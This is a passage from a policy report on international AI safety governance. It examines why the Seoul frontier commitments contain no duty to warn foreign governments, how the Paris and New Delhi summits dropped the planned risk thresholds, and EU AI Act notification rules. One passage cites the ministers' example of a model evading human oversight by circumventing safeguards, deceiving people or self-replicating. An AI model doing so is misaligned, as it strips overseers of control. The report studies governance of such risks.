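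OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed common standards for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed an agreed capability limit. That would be earlier than any notice in the current policies. But the proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

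## Why there is no duty to inform foreign governments

The officials and companies that announced the Seoul commitments did not explain why the text contains no duty to inform foreign governments. The UK government's press release of 21 May 2024 quotes the British prime minister, a British and a Korean minister, and more than twenty executives and outside observers. None of them discusses which governments should be told about a dangerous model.

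Lee Jong-ho, the Korean science minister, said that no single country or company could ensure AI safety alone. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto said that government leaders could not see enough to assess the risks of frontier models. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, wanted "interoperable" thresholds and broad sharing of experience, so that countries would not repeat the same mistakes. People at the summit clearly knew that the problem crossed borders, but these remarks do not show whether anyone proposed a notification clause.

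All five explanations below are inferences from the final text, the documents that came before it and the events around the summit. An account by a British, Korean or company negotiator would be much better evidence, but this report does not have one. Even a single early draft of the commitments could overturn any of these explanations.

The text contains no firm duty to tell any government that a model has crossed a threshold, and it names no governments other than home governments as recipients of information. An explanation for one of these gaps may not account for the other.

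### What earlier documents asked of developers

According to the UK government, the Seoul commitments built on the American voluntary commitments of 2023 and a G7 code of conduct. British officials also had an October 2023 paper on safety processes, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 already imposed reporting rules on American developers.

In the July 2023 version of the American commitments, reproduced in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, companies would "establish or join a forum or mechanism" through which they could share news of advances in frontier capabilities and of emerging threats. The Seoul preamble kept the general aim of sharing information but left out the forum.

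Eight more companies joined in September, and the wording became more cautious. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) required any sharing through the forum to be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contracts, so a company could now cite a contract as a reason not to share information. But one of the eight, Cohere, is Canadian, so its agreement to engage closely, as appropriate, with "governments, including the U.S. government" covered a foreign government.

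Under the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, developers should share evaluation reports and information on dangerous capabilities with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate". The code does not limit these authorities to the developer's own country, though reporting should protect intellectual property. Inflection AI, which later signed the Seoul commitments, supported the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* because it would help earlier commitments operate "not just in the US but globally".

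The UK government's paper was the most detailed. Besides the notices when a model meets a threshold and before deployment, it suggested updates during training. These would include any dangerous capabilities that had emerged and whether the developer had expected them. Developers would also report security incidents and near misses.

The American order was the only one of the four documents with legal force. It required developers to report on their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of red-team tests, and all these reports went to the American government. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, four months before the Seoul summit. In September, the department proposed replacing the survey with quarterly notifications.

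| Document | Whom developers inform | About what | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| American commitments, July 2023 | Companies and governments, including the US government | Dangerous or emergent capabilities, safety risks, attempts to get around safeguards | Voluntary |
| UK paper, October 2023 | Relevant national or intergovernmental authorities | A model meeting a risk threshold, then the remaining risk before deployment | Optional suggestion |
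| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Relevant public authorities, as appropriate, among others | Evaluation reports, safety risks, dangerous capabilities | Voluntary |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | The US government | Training plans, security, red-team results | Mandatory until January 2025 |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Trusted actors, including home governments, as appropriate | Details that developers cannot publish | Voluntary |

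Like the four earlier documents, the Seoul text does not oblige developers to warn foreign governments, but its wording is narrower. The three voluntary documents referred to governments or authorities in general, while the Seoul text specifically names the home government. It also omits dangerous capabilities as a subject for sharing, and the notice that the UK had suggested when a model meets a threshold. "Trusted actors" is still broad enough to include every recipient in the earlier documents, so developers lost no freedom to share.

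### Warning other states as a task for governments

The drafters may have left it to governments to warn one another. Governments normally do this through diplomats or security services, who can judge how much to reveal. At Bletchley, governments had planned to share test results with countries where a model would be deployed, and by the time of the Seoul summit some had begun to set up the necessary links. The British and American AI safety institutes had agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. The British institute had also announced a partnership with its Canadian counterpart.

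Under such an arrangement, the home government passes on the warning. But the Seoul commitments did not require it to, since no state had signed them.

American law may have made it harder to pass on a warning. The Commerce Department collected its reports under the Defense Production Act of 1950. According to the Federal Register notice, the Act prohibits publishing or disclosing the information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. It is unclear whether a confidential message to an ally would count as disclosure, but a cautious government lawyer might have advised against sending one.

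This explanation also fits badly with the weak clause on home governments. If the drafters had expected states to warn each other, they would have needed each state to hear promptly from its own developers, but they wrote only "should" and "as appropriate". They may have relied on national law to fill the gap, though American reporting rules could not fill it for Mistral AI in France or Zhipu.ai in China.

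### Winning signatures in rival countries

The British government wanted companies from both the United States and China to sign the commitments. A general duty to inform foreign governments would have required Zhipu.ai to report a dangerous model to Washington, and OpenAI to report one to Beijing. Either company could have expected trouble at home as a result. Because the commitments were voluntary, a company that disliked a clause could refuse to sign. China's government did not join the ministers' agreement.

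The timing fits this explanation. None of the fifteen companies that accepted the White House commitments in 2023 was Chinese, and the phrase "among companies and governments" no longer appeared in the text Zhipu.ai accepted in 2024. But the Seoul preamble also shortens several other headings, and the timing alone cannot show that Zhipu.ai or anyone else objected to the phrase.

The drafters could also have required notice without making every company report to every government. They could have named an international body as the recipient, which the UK paper already allowed for, so that Zhipu.ai would not have had to write directly to the US government. They could have asked each company to agree on a list of foreign recipients with its home government, or limited the notice to countries where the company planned to offer the model.

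Signatories also promised to give up a model altogether if they could not make it safe enough, which looks much more demanding than a duty to inform foreign governments. They may have found this promise easier to accept because it concerns an extreme case that each company judges for itself, whereas they might have had to notify governments about their next model. Even so, a duty to inform qualified by "should" and "as appropriate" seems unlikely to have driven away a company that was willing to accept the rest.

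### Protecting secrets

The drafters may also have worried that findings about a dangerous model would reach attackers or competitors. In its October 2023 paper, the UK government warned that publishing dangerous capabilities, or the methods for bringing them out, could "motivate or help other actors to acquire these capabilities". Export controls might also legally restrict sending technical details abroad, and Anthropic's 2026 policy allows redactions for that reason. It is unclear how far such controls would have restricted a short warning in 2024, since a notice that a model has crossed a threshold need not describe any technical method.

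Sharing information with foreign governments raises a further worry because some have their own AI developers to support. An American company might fear, for example, that French officials would pass what they learned about its model to Mistral AI. Each additional recipient also increases the risk of a leak.

Some argue that warning foreign governments about a capability mostly helps rivals, by proving that it is achievable and showing whom to copy or steal from. Others argue that capable rivals soon find out anyway, while governments that hear nothing cannot prepare. The effect of a warning depends largely on who receives it and how much detail it contains.

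Confidential channels can reduce these risks, and the UK paper described how they might work. Developers would give complete information to central government authorities with strong security, which could then pass commercial information on to industry in aggregated or anonymised form. If tests involved national security, officials with the right clearance could work in a secure environment. Belfield later proposed a similar approach, in which the public gets a summary and trusted actors get the details.

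The clause on trusted actors covers exactly the information that a developer cannot publish. Secrecy is therefore a good reason not to publish a finding, but a poor explanation for why the clause names only one kind of government as a possible private recipient.

Companies had also begun to accept foreign scrutiny. The testing access promised at Bletchley meant that an American company would let a foreign government's staff examine an unreleased model, which could reveal much more than a brief notice. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* had already recommended that developers voluntarily share capability evaluations and their use of computing power with the British government. The proposal drew on interviews with British officials and staff at leading developers.

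These examples have limits. Developers were slow to keep the Bletchley promise, and a company willing to work with one foreign institute it knows well may still refuse a duty to inform dozens of governments.

### Leaving thresholds to ministers

Ministers were addressing shared thresholds in their own statement, so those drafting the company commitments may have thought it premature to require notice before governments had agreed on what they wanted to be told.

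Agreeing on when a risk is severe does not settle who must warn whom. The UK government's summary of the ministers' plans mentions thresholds, testing guidelines and further scientific reports, but it includes no channel for warnings and names nobody to write the notification clause that would still have been needed. China also did not join the agreement, so shared thresholds would not have bound one of the two countries where a warning mattered most.

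### Immature tests

In 2024 it would have been difficult to define a test result that every developer had to report. The UK government's paper said thresholds should be so specific that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met one. But it also said that, because the science was so young, no set of tests was likely to detect all the identified risks reliably enough. There were no accepted methods for testing many properties of a model.

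The public bodies that might have checked such reports were also new. Shortly before the Seoul summit, the UK AI Safety Institute had just over thirty technical researchers and was publishing its first technical post on model evaluations, according to its *Fourth progress report*. A strict duty based on such evaluations might have produced many false alarms and missed some real dangers.

However, a notification duty does not need one trigger for all companies. Each developer could have reported when a model crossed one of its own thresholds, as the UK paper suggested despite its doubts about testing. Such reports would have been hard to compare. But under the Seoul text, developers use the same thresholds to decide whether to abandon a model, and a result reliable enough to justify writing off an expensive training run is reliable enough to report to a government.

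The U.S. Commerce Department's proposal also used a trigger that required no capability test. Each quarter, a company would notify the department of any planned training run using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The department would then send questions, including some about red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. But developers can count operations before anyone has agreed on how to test for dangerous capabilities, and governments can use the count to decide which developers to question.

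Developers can also report uncertain results as uncertain, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026. Immature tests raise the risk of false alarms, but they also raise the risk that a developer will underestimate its own model, which gives outsiders more reason to want the evidence early.

### A reasonable omission or a mistake

Much of the case for the drafters depends on the circumstances of May 2024. Even four months later, the Commerce Department wrote that its 10²⁶ threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that at most fifteen companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters. Few governments had an office ready to receive a warning about an AI model, let alone keep that warning secure. More than half of the signatories were American, and the American government already had compulsory reporting. The next summit was less than nine months away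 and could have added whatever was missing.

The wide range of signatories also had value. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the participation of Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and a Chinese company. Its author was half inclined to call the result "the best possible commitment" short of every company adopting a specific safety policy, but worried mainly that hardly anyone checked what such policies contained or whether companies followed them.

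The American reporting rules, however, proved fragile. President Trump revoked the order behind them on 20 January 2025, eight months after the Seoul summit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CIO Dive reported that he considered the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and bad for innovation. After the revocation, a drafter could no longer rely on American law to keep at least one home government informed.

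A clause in the Seoul text would not have disappeared in the same way. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the revocation did not undo companies' voluntary commitments to the White House. But their results also give reason to doubt how much such a clause would have achieved. They scored sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight White House commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

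Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have done more than they disclosed, since most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. Confidential warnings to governments would be even harder to verify, because they leave little public evidence by design. Wang and colleagues also criticise the commitments' vague wording and the lack of any system for monitoring them. A notification clause in the Seoul text would have needed precise wording and a way for outsiders to confirm that companies were following it.

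Even a weak clause could have helped, and the British government had already written most of one in October 2023. The drafters could have added that developers should inform relevant government authorities, at home and abroad as appropriate, when a model meets a threshold. Companies would have remained free to decide that telling a particular government was inappropriate, but each would have had to consider the question when writing its safety framework, and a foreign official could have asked for the answer. Rivalry between states and immature tests were good reasons in 2024 not to make every company report to every government, but much weaker reasons to leave out this clause.

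## What the Paris summit did with the Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish their safety frameworks before the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Governments planned to draw up proposals by then on the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. A little over half of the companies published their frameworks around the deadline. The governments' closing declaration, the Paris Statement, contains no threshold proposals and no arrangement for warning other countries about a dangerous model.

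### What ministers had planned

The governments' task comes from paragraph W3 of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without appropriate safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. The ministers aimed to develop "proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. This committed them to very little, since they could do it without adopting any of the proposals.

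They gave two examples of a severe risk. The first is a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. "Non-state actors" covers terrorist groups and lone attackers, but not governments using a model in their own weapons programmes. The example resembles the companies' lower biological thresholds, but it does not specify how much training the attackers have or what to compare the model's help with.

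The second example is a model that could evade human oversight, for example by getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or replicating and adapting itself without explicit human approval. The ministers included a model's "propensity" to do these things as well as its capability. This is useful because a threshold based only on capability does not distinguish a model that could deceive its developers but never does from one that does so regularly.

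Neither of the ministers' examples mentions cyberattacks or automated AI research, although most company frameworks cover both. Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level in 2026 because of its cybersecurity abilities. But the ministers did not present the examples as a complete list, so a proposal made before Paris could have added these dangers.

The Ministerial Statement places no duty to notify on companies or governments. The ministers recognised their growing role in promoting outside evaluations of models developed in their own countries, and their AI safety institutes planned to share best practices and evaluation datasets "as appropriate". With a shared dataset, a Japanese institute can run the same test as an American one, but only on models it has access to, and it does not learn what the Americans found. The smaller group at Bletchley had gone further by planning to share test outcomes.

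### How many companies published

In September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. Magic had not yet signed the Seoul commitments, so thirteen of the sixteen original signatories still had no framework.

About a month after the deadline, METR's running list had frameworks from eleven of the signatories, which by then numbered twenty. The additions were from Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, which labelled its framework a draft. Ten of the eleven were among the original sixteen signatories, and the exception was Magic. The six original signatories that had not published were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

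The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog non-profit, judged the same sixteen companies much less favourably. It announced on 19 February that ten of them had not fully kept the promise. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, the project's Seoul Commitment Tracker rated six companies as fully compliant, four as partly compliant and six as falling short.

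The two results are compatible. The six that fell short are presumably the six without a framework, while the four in the middle had published one that lacked something the Seoul text requires. Meta and xAI, for example, are on METR's list of published frameworks, but the Midas Project faulted both. The project's highest letter grade was a B-minus, for Anthropic.

Later counts differ for smaller reasons. METR's March 2025 comparison lists twelve companies instead of eleven. The extra one is most likely Nvidia, the only name added in METR's December list. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of twenty signatories failed to publish, which matches METR's twelve if IBM and Samsung count as failures. METR lists those two separately because each had published a different kind of document.

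| Count | Companies covered | Result | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's list, about March 2025 | 20 | 11 published, 7 had not, 2 listed separately | Counts any published framework, including a draft |
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | The original 16 | 6 complied, 4 partly complied, 6 fell short | Checks each component of the promise |
| METR's comparison, March 2025 | 20 | 12 published | Probably adds Nvidia |
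| *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, November 2025 | 20 | 8 had not published | Appears to count IBM and Samsung as failures |

The deadline seems to have prompted the willing companies to publish. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review that began at the Bletchley summit, counted at least twelve companies with published or announced frameworks, over half of them announced that year. If these are METR's twelve, at least seven frameworks appeared between January and March. METR added no more companies to its list for the rest of the year. The remaining eight signatories had no new deadline, and they had faced few consequences for missing the first one beyond a bad grade from a watchdog.

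Three of the four late signatories had hardly any time to prepare a framework, since the British government added them to its official page only three days before the summit. The fourth, Magic, already had one. The short notice is a fair excuse for not having a framework in February, but 01.AI and MiniMax still had none on METR's list in December.

### A different agenda in Paris

France had planned a broader summit from early on. Around the time of Seoul, its ambassador for digital affairs, Henri Verdier, outlined five tracks and working groups for Paris, according to *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit* by IFOW, a British institute that studies work. The organisers involved more than 700 people and organisations in these groups and consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. According to the organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, respondents did not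 want to be "passive consumers" of AI and wanted a say in its design and governance.

One working group dealt with governance and could have taken up the ministers' plan. It met for seven months and included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, roughly the mix that paragraph W3 called for. But the group spent its time mapping everything that AI governance might include, from technical standards to linguistic diversity. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by its co-chairs Singh and Verdier, mentions safety frameworks once, as one item on that map, and does not mention severe-risk thresholds.

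The group also reviewed existing governance initiatives, based on what the organisations behind them had declared. The rapporteurs did not publish the review because they had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to verify those declarations. Governments would have faced the same problem with shared thresholds, since somebody has to check a developer's account of its own model.

More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries came to the Paris summit, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. The British had capped the Bletchley summit at 100 people representing 30 countries. The larger size made consensus harder but helped President Emmanuel Macron attract investors, and France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion.

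CSIS found that many signatories had kept their promise to publish safety frameworks, but that none presented its framework at the Paris summit, where companies talked about innovation and new products instead. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence and security institute RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that participants hastily organised their own sessions on the frameworks in hotels around the city. He described letting companies present and improve their frameworks as one of the original aims of the summit series.

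Meanwhile, French officials promoted Mistral AI and other French start-ups, as Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* recounted. Mistral had missed a deadline that fell on the summit's opening day, and France, as its home government, was best placed to ask why.

### The Paris Statement and its leaked draft

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has six short numbered paragraphs. Its priorities include narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration, shaping a good future for workers and making AI sustainable. Safety appears in a list of desirable qualities and again among the subjects for "global reflection".

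Only the fifth paragraph discusses the earlier summits. The signatories "commend the role" of Bletchley and Seoul in advancing cooperation on safety, and they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They also promise to keep addressing risks to information integrity and to "continue the work on AI transparency". Transparency could include telling other governments about a dangerous model, but the paragraph doesn't specify who should be transparent with whom, or about what.

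eTrade for all, a platform on digital trade, read the verb "note" as falling just short of ignoring the commitments. But leaders in Seoul had already used the same verb, so the company text lost little standing in Paris. The governments' own plan suffered more, because the signatories did not mention paragraph W3, explain what had happened to the proposals or set a new date. They named several coming events at which to follow up on their commitments, including a summit in Kigali and the World AI Conference, but gave none of them the task of working on thresholds.

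Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, had warned about this before the summit. Transformer's *Leaked* printed a draft dated 30 January 2025 and compared it with the ministers' plan from Seoul, pointing out that the draft contained neither thresholds nor a roadmap for developing them. After the summit, Transformer called the final text identical to that draft.

The final version is almost identical to the leaked one. It fills in the number of participating countries, names the founders of a new platform for public-interest AI, and adds a reference to an earlier UN summit on the information society and a note limiting the text to civil uses. The version that the Council of the European Union sent to member states on 7 February, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has one different sentence, which is about mapping AI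 governance, where the leaked and final texts take note of discussions in international forums. None of the three versions contains a threshold or a notification arrangement.

Most of the negotiation was over before the delegates arrived. EU members had unanimously approved the statement on the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), which labels it a non-binding instrument ("NBI"). An earlier draft may have addressed thresholds, but the one dated 30 January did not. It drew criticism after it leaked, but the final statement did not address thresholds either.

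### Who signed and who refused

Reports differ slightly on the number of signatories. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gave 58 countries, BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gave 60, and CSIS gave 61 countries and regional blocs. An early list printed with the AI Action Summit text has 58 country entries, but Estonia appears twice, so it names only 57 countries. The higher totals probably include regional bodies or later signatures. The list also includes one AI company, Hugging Face, but none of the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments.

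Twenty-one of the 27 countries behind the Seoul Ministerial Statement are on that early list. They had planned to develop threshold proposals before the Paris summit, but the text they signed there did not mention those proposals. Of the other six, the United Kingdom and the United States openly declined to sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are also missing from the list, though some of them may have signed later.

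China moved in the opposite direction and signed in Paris. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, notes that China had stayed out of the governments' texts in Seoul without ruling out later participation, but it gives no Chinese explanation for either decision.

A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but had not signed it because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Downing Street denied that it had followed the Americans, and told Reuters that Britain would only sign initiatives in its national interest. Five months later, a minister answering a question from the House of Lords repeated the spokesperson's explanation almost word for word (Twycross,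 2025).

Neither the spokesperson nor Twycross mentioned thresholds, although the lack of thresholds for weapons risks would fit the British complaint very well. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open opportunities to work closely with the United States.

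*'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025) reported that the American government gave no exact reason. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, but he was speaking about policy in general. CSIS cited reports that the Americans disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. The RUSI commentary cited a Times report that the United States had demanded a statement omitting existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The final text does mention the United Nations and sustainability, so if the Times report is accurate, France did not fully accept the American terms.

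France would have struggled to satisfy both Britain and the United States. Britain wanted more about security, while the United States reportedly wanted the gravest risks left out. A paragraph on thresholds might have won over Britain, but it would probably have given the United States another reason to refuse to sign. The US administration that agreed to the Seoul plan had also left office three weeks before the summit.

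### Was the broader agenda a mistake?

The best-known critics attacked the summit's lack of urgency. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it a "missed opportunity" and, according to Davies, wanted the next one to focus on the risks of AI, its economic effects and the need for democracies to keep the lead. Max Tegmark, the physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, said that the declaration did not address security threats and that countries had not signed it because it was weak. His institute had urged governments not to sign. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

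None of these complaints concerned a duty to inform other governments. Amodei's wish for democracies to stay ahead is even in tension with a general duty to do so, because a warning to every government would also reach China. Transformer made the most specific criticism, that governments had dropped a task they had set themselves nine months earlier. Someone who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe can still accept this criticism, since it depends only on comparing two texts.

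Other critics wanted the summit to do more about present harms. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told Davies that the communiqué did not adequately address real-world risks or the inequality between large technology companies and smaller countries. Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, said that a text drafted by so many countries tends to include only what all of them can accept. She added that the signatories had committed only to keep talking about fundamental rights.

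Defenders of the summit thought Bletchley and Seoul had concentrated on the wrong dangers. eTrade for all welcomed the move from speculative long-term risks to jobs, market concentration and the public good, and quoted Vance's warning that safety rules may benefit the large companies that ask for them. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green took a milder view in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcoming the shift away from existential threats though they too considered the summit a missed opportunity. The organisers argued mainly for wider access to AI. Most countries have no frontier developer, and their governments have good reason to care more about affordable AI and local jobs than about an American company's test results. Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco and Chile were among the founders of the public-interest platform.

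This is a strong case for adding subjects to the agenda but a weak one for dropping thresholds. The ministers' first example, help with chemical or biological weapons, is a security problem that governments have worked on for decades. Vance's point about large companies applies better to licences and expensive compliance rules than to a duty to warn, which would fall mainly on those companies. Countries without a frontier developer have the most to gain from warnings, because every dangerous frontier model is foreign to them.

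Ó hÉigeartaigh, by contrast, thought in his RUSI commentary that it would be a mistake to push security back into a summit with such a broad agenda. He proposed separate channels for the most advanced models. Britain and the United States would start with joint testing and later include allied countries, while a state such as Singapore would help build common ground with China. He expected the Trump administration to accept a narrow focus more easily. It probably would, but starting with two governments and then adding their allies could leave countries such as Kenya and Nigeria waiting a long time for a warning.

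### New Delhi

The fourth summit, in February 2026, was the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). This time the United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the closing text. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations as endorsers, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the total at 91.

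The declaration, reproduced in full in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026), contains no thresholds, no arrangement for disclosure or notification, and no mention of Seoul or the companies' commitments. In the section on security, governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and write that it remains important to better understand "potential security aspects". They also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices. A government could use such benchmarks to test a model it already has, but not to find out about a model that a foreign developer is keeping in-house.

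| | Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Paris Statement, 2025 | New Delhi Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Agreed | Did not sign | Endorsed |
| United Kingdom | Agreed | Did not sign | Endorsed |
| China | Did not agree | Signed | Endorsed |
| Plan for severe-risk thresholds | Yes | No | No |
| Duty to notify other governments | No | No | No |

As in Paris, the wording was nearly final before the summit began. The revised draft of 10 February, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already has the same section on security. Daily Sabah reported that analysts had expected little because of the summit's broad focus and the vague promises made at earlier summits.

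The voluntary measures that governments endorsed in New Delhi were already weakening. A version of Anthropic's policy without the pledge to pause took effect on 24 February, three days after the declaration was published. In July the Future of Life Institute reported that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute again gave Anthropic the best grade, a C-plus, and failed three companies, including Mistral AI.

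## How news of a dangerous capability reaches other governments now

As of late 2026, a government can learn about a dangerous model built abroad by reading what the developer publishes, testing the model under a voluntary agreement, or hearing from another country's testers. Six American companies also share such information with one another, the European Commission receives reports under EU law, and the United States and China have agreed to alert each other to serious incidents. None of these routes came from the Paris Statement. Only EU law obliges foreign developers to report anything, and it does not require a report at the moment a model crosses a capability threshold.

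### Publications and voluntary tests

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which Google calls a model card. Every government can read it on the same day without any special arrangement. But it appears only if the developer releases the model, and it can come late, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also leaves out whatever the developer considers too sensitive to publish.

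A foreign institute can learn more, and earlier, by testing a model before release. Britain's AI Security Institute does such testing but has no legal right to see any model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the House of Commons published on 18 November, lists the lack of statutory access among the gaps in British law. The committee found that the institute depends on voluntary cooperation, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

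A developer can keep the institute from seeing a dangerous model by not inviting it, and British officials may never learn that the model exists. The committee wants a new regulator that can require independent checks and pause high-risk training, and it wants the rules to apply during development as well as after release. It also recommends mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses, but none of these proposals is law yet.

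One institute's findings may reach others through an international network. Nine countries and the European Commission launched it in November 2024, without China, to develop common ways of testing advanced models. The network helps a Japanese tester learn how British colleagues run an evaluation, but it does not require the British to share their results. Their agreement with the developer may also forbid them from doing so.

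### What companies tell one another

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about severe risks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six are American if Google DeepMind is counted under its parent company.

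The agreement covers flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards, and attempts to steal or manipulate a model. It also covers "capabilities of concern", which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as in weapons development or cyberattacks. A foreign government would especially want to hear about these. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported in February 2026 that members had shared information under the agreement. Its examples were security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, so an outsider cannot tell whether any company has told the others that an unreleased model crossed a threshold.

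Governments do not take part. In May 2026 the Forum was still planning to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners", although its founding mandate includes them. The companies may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, which include improving their tests and safeguards but not warning a government. A company that learned this way that a competitor's model could design pathogens might therefore be unable to alert even its own government, unless a law required it to.

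The Frontier Model Forum keeps information-sharing between companies separate from legal reporting to governments, on the grounds that companies would share less if taking part exposed them to reporting duties. This is probably true, but the separation also keeps governments out of the channel in which companies are likely to be most open.

### The notice that EU law requires

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer from outside the EU must first appoint a representative there. The Act therefore gives a foreign authority, the European Commission, a legal claim to information from Californian companies that place models on that market. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce that claim since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever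 is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", mainly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is close to the Seoul definition of frontier AI. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order.

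Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets this condition or the developer learns that it will. Companies plan their computing power in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. A developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the developer sends no notice, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk.

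The Commission must also publish a list of these models, subject to commercial confidentiality. Governments outside the EU can therefore at least see that a model exists.

Article 52 specifies who must notify whom, about what event and by when, which is more of a notification duty than the Seoul text contains. But in practice the event is usually that a model's training has used a certain amount of computation. If two companies each trained a model with the same amount of computation, and only one of the models could help a novice make a pathogen, the Commission would receive much the same notice about both. Since August, though, officials have been able to follow up by demanding documents.

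### Model reports and incident reports

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, but it is still bound by the Act and can demonstrate compliance in another way.

A company that has signed the Code's safety chapter must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market. The report covers the risks the company identified, its test results, its safeguards, and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. Because the Code requires measurable risk tiers, if a model has reached a dangerous tier, its report should show that. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the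 company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits an interim version without delay.

The Code comes closer than any other current rule to making a developer tell a foreign authority that a model has crossed a threshold. It requires something like the notice before deployment that the British government suggested in 2023, but not the earlier notice when a model meets a threshold. A company could therefore know for months that its model had crossed a threshold before it had to report it to the AI Office. The exception for national security could also matter a great deal, because the American government might restrict the very details about weapons that European officials would need.

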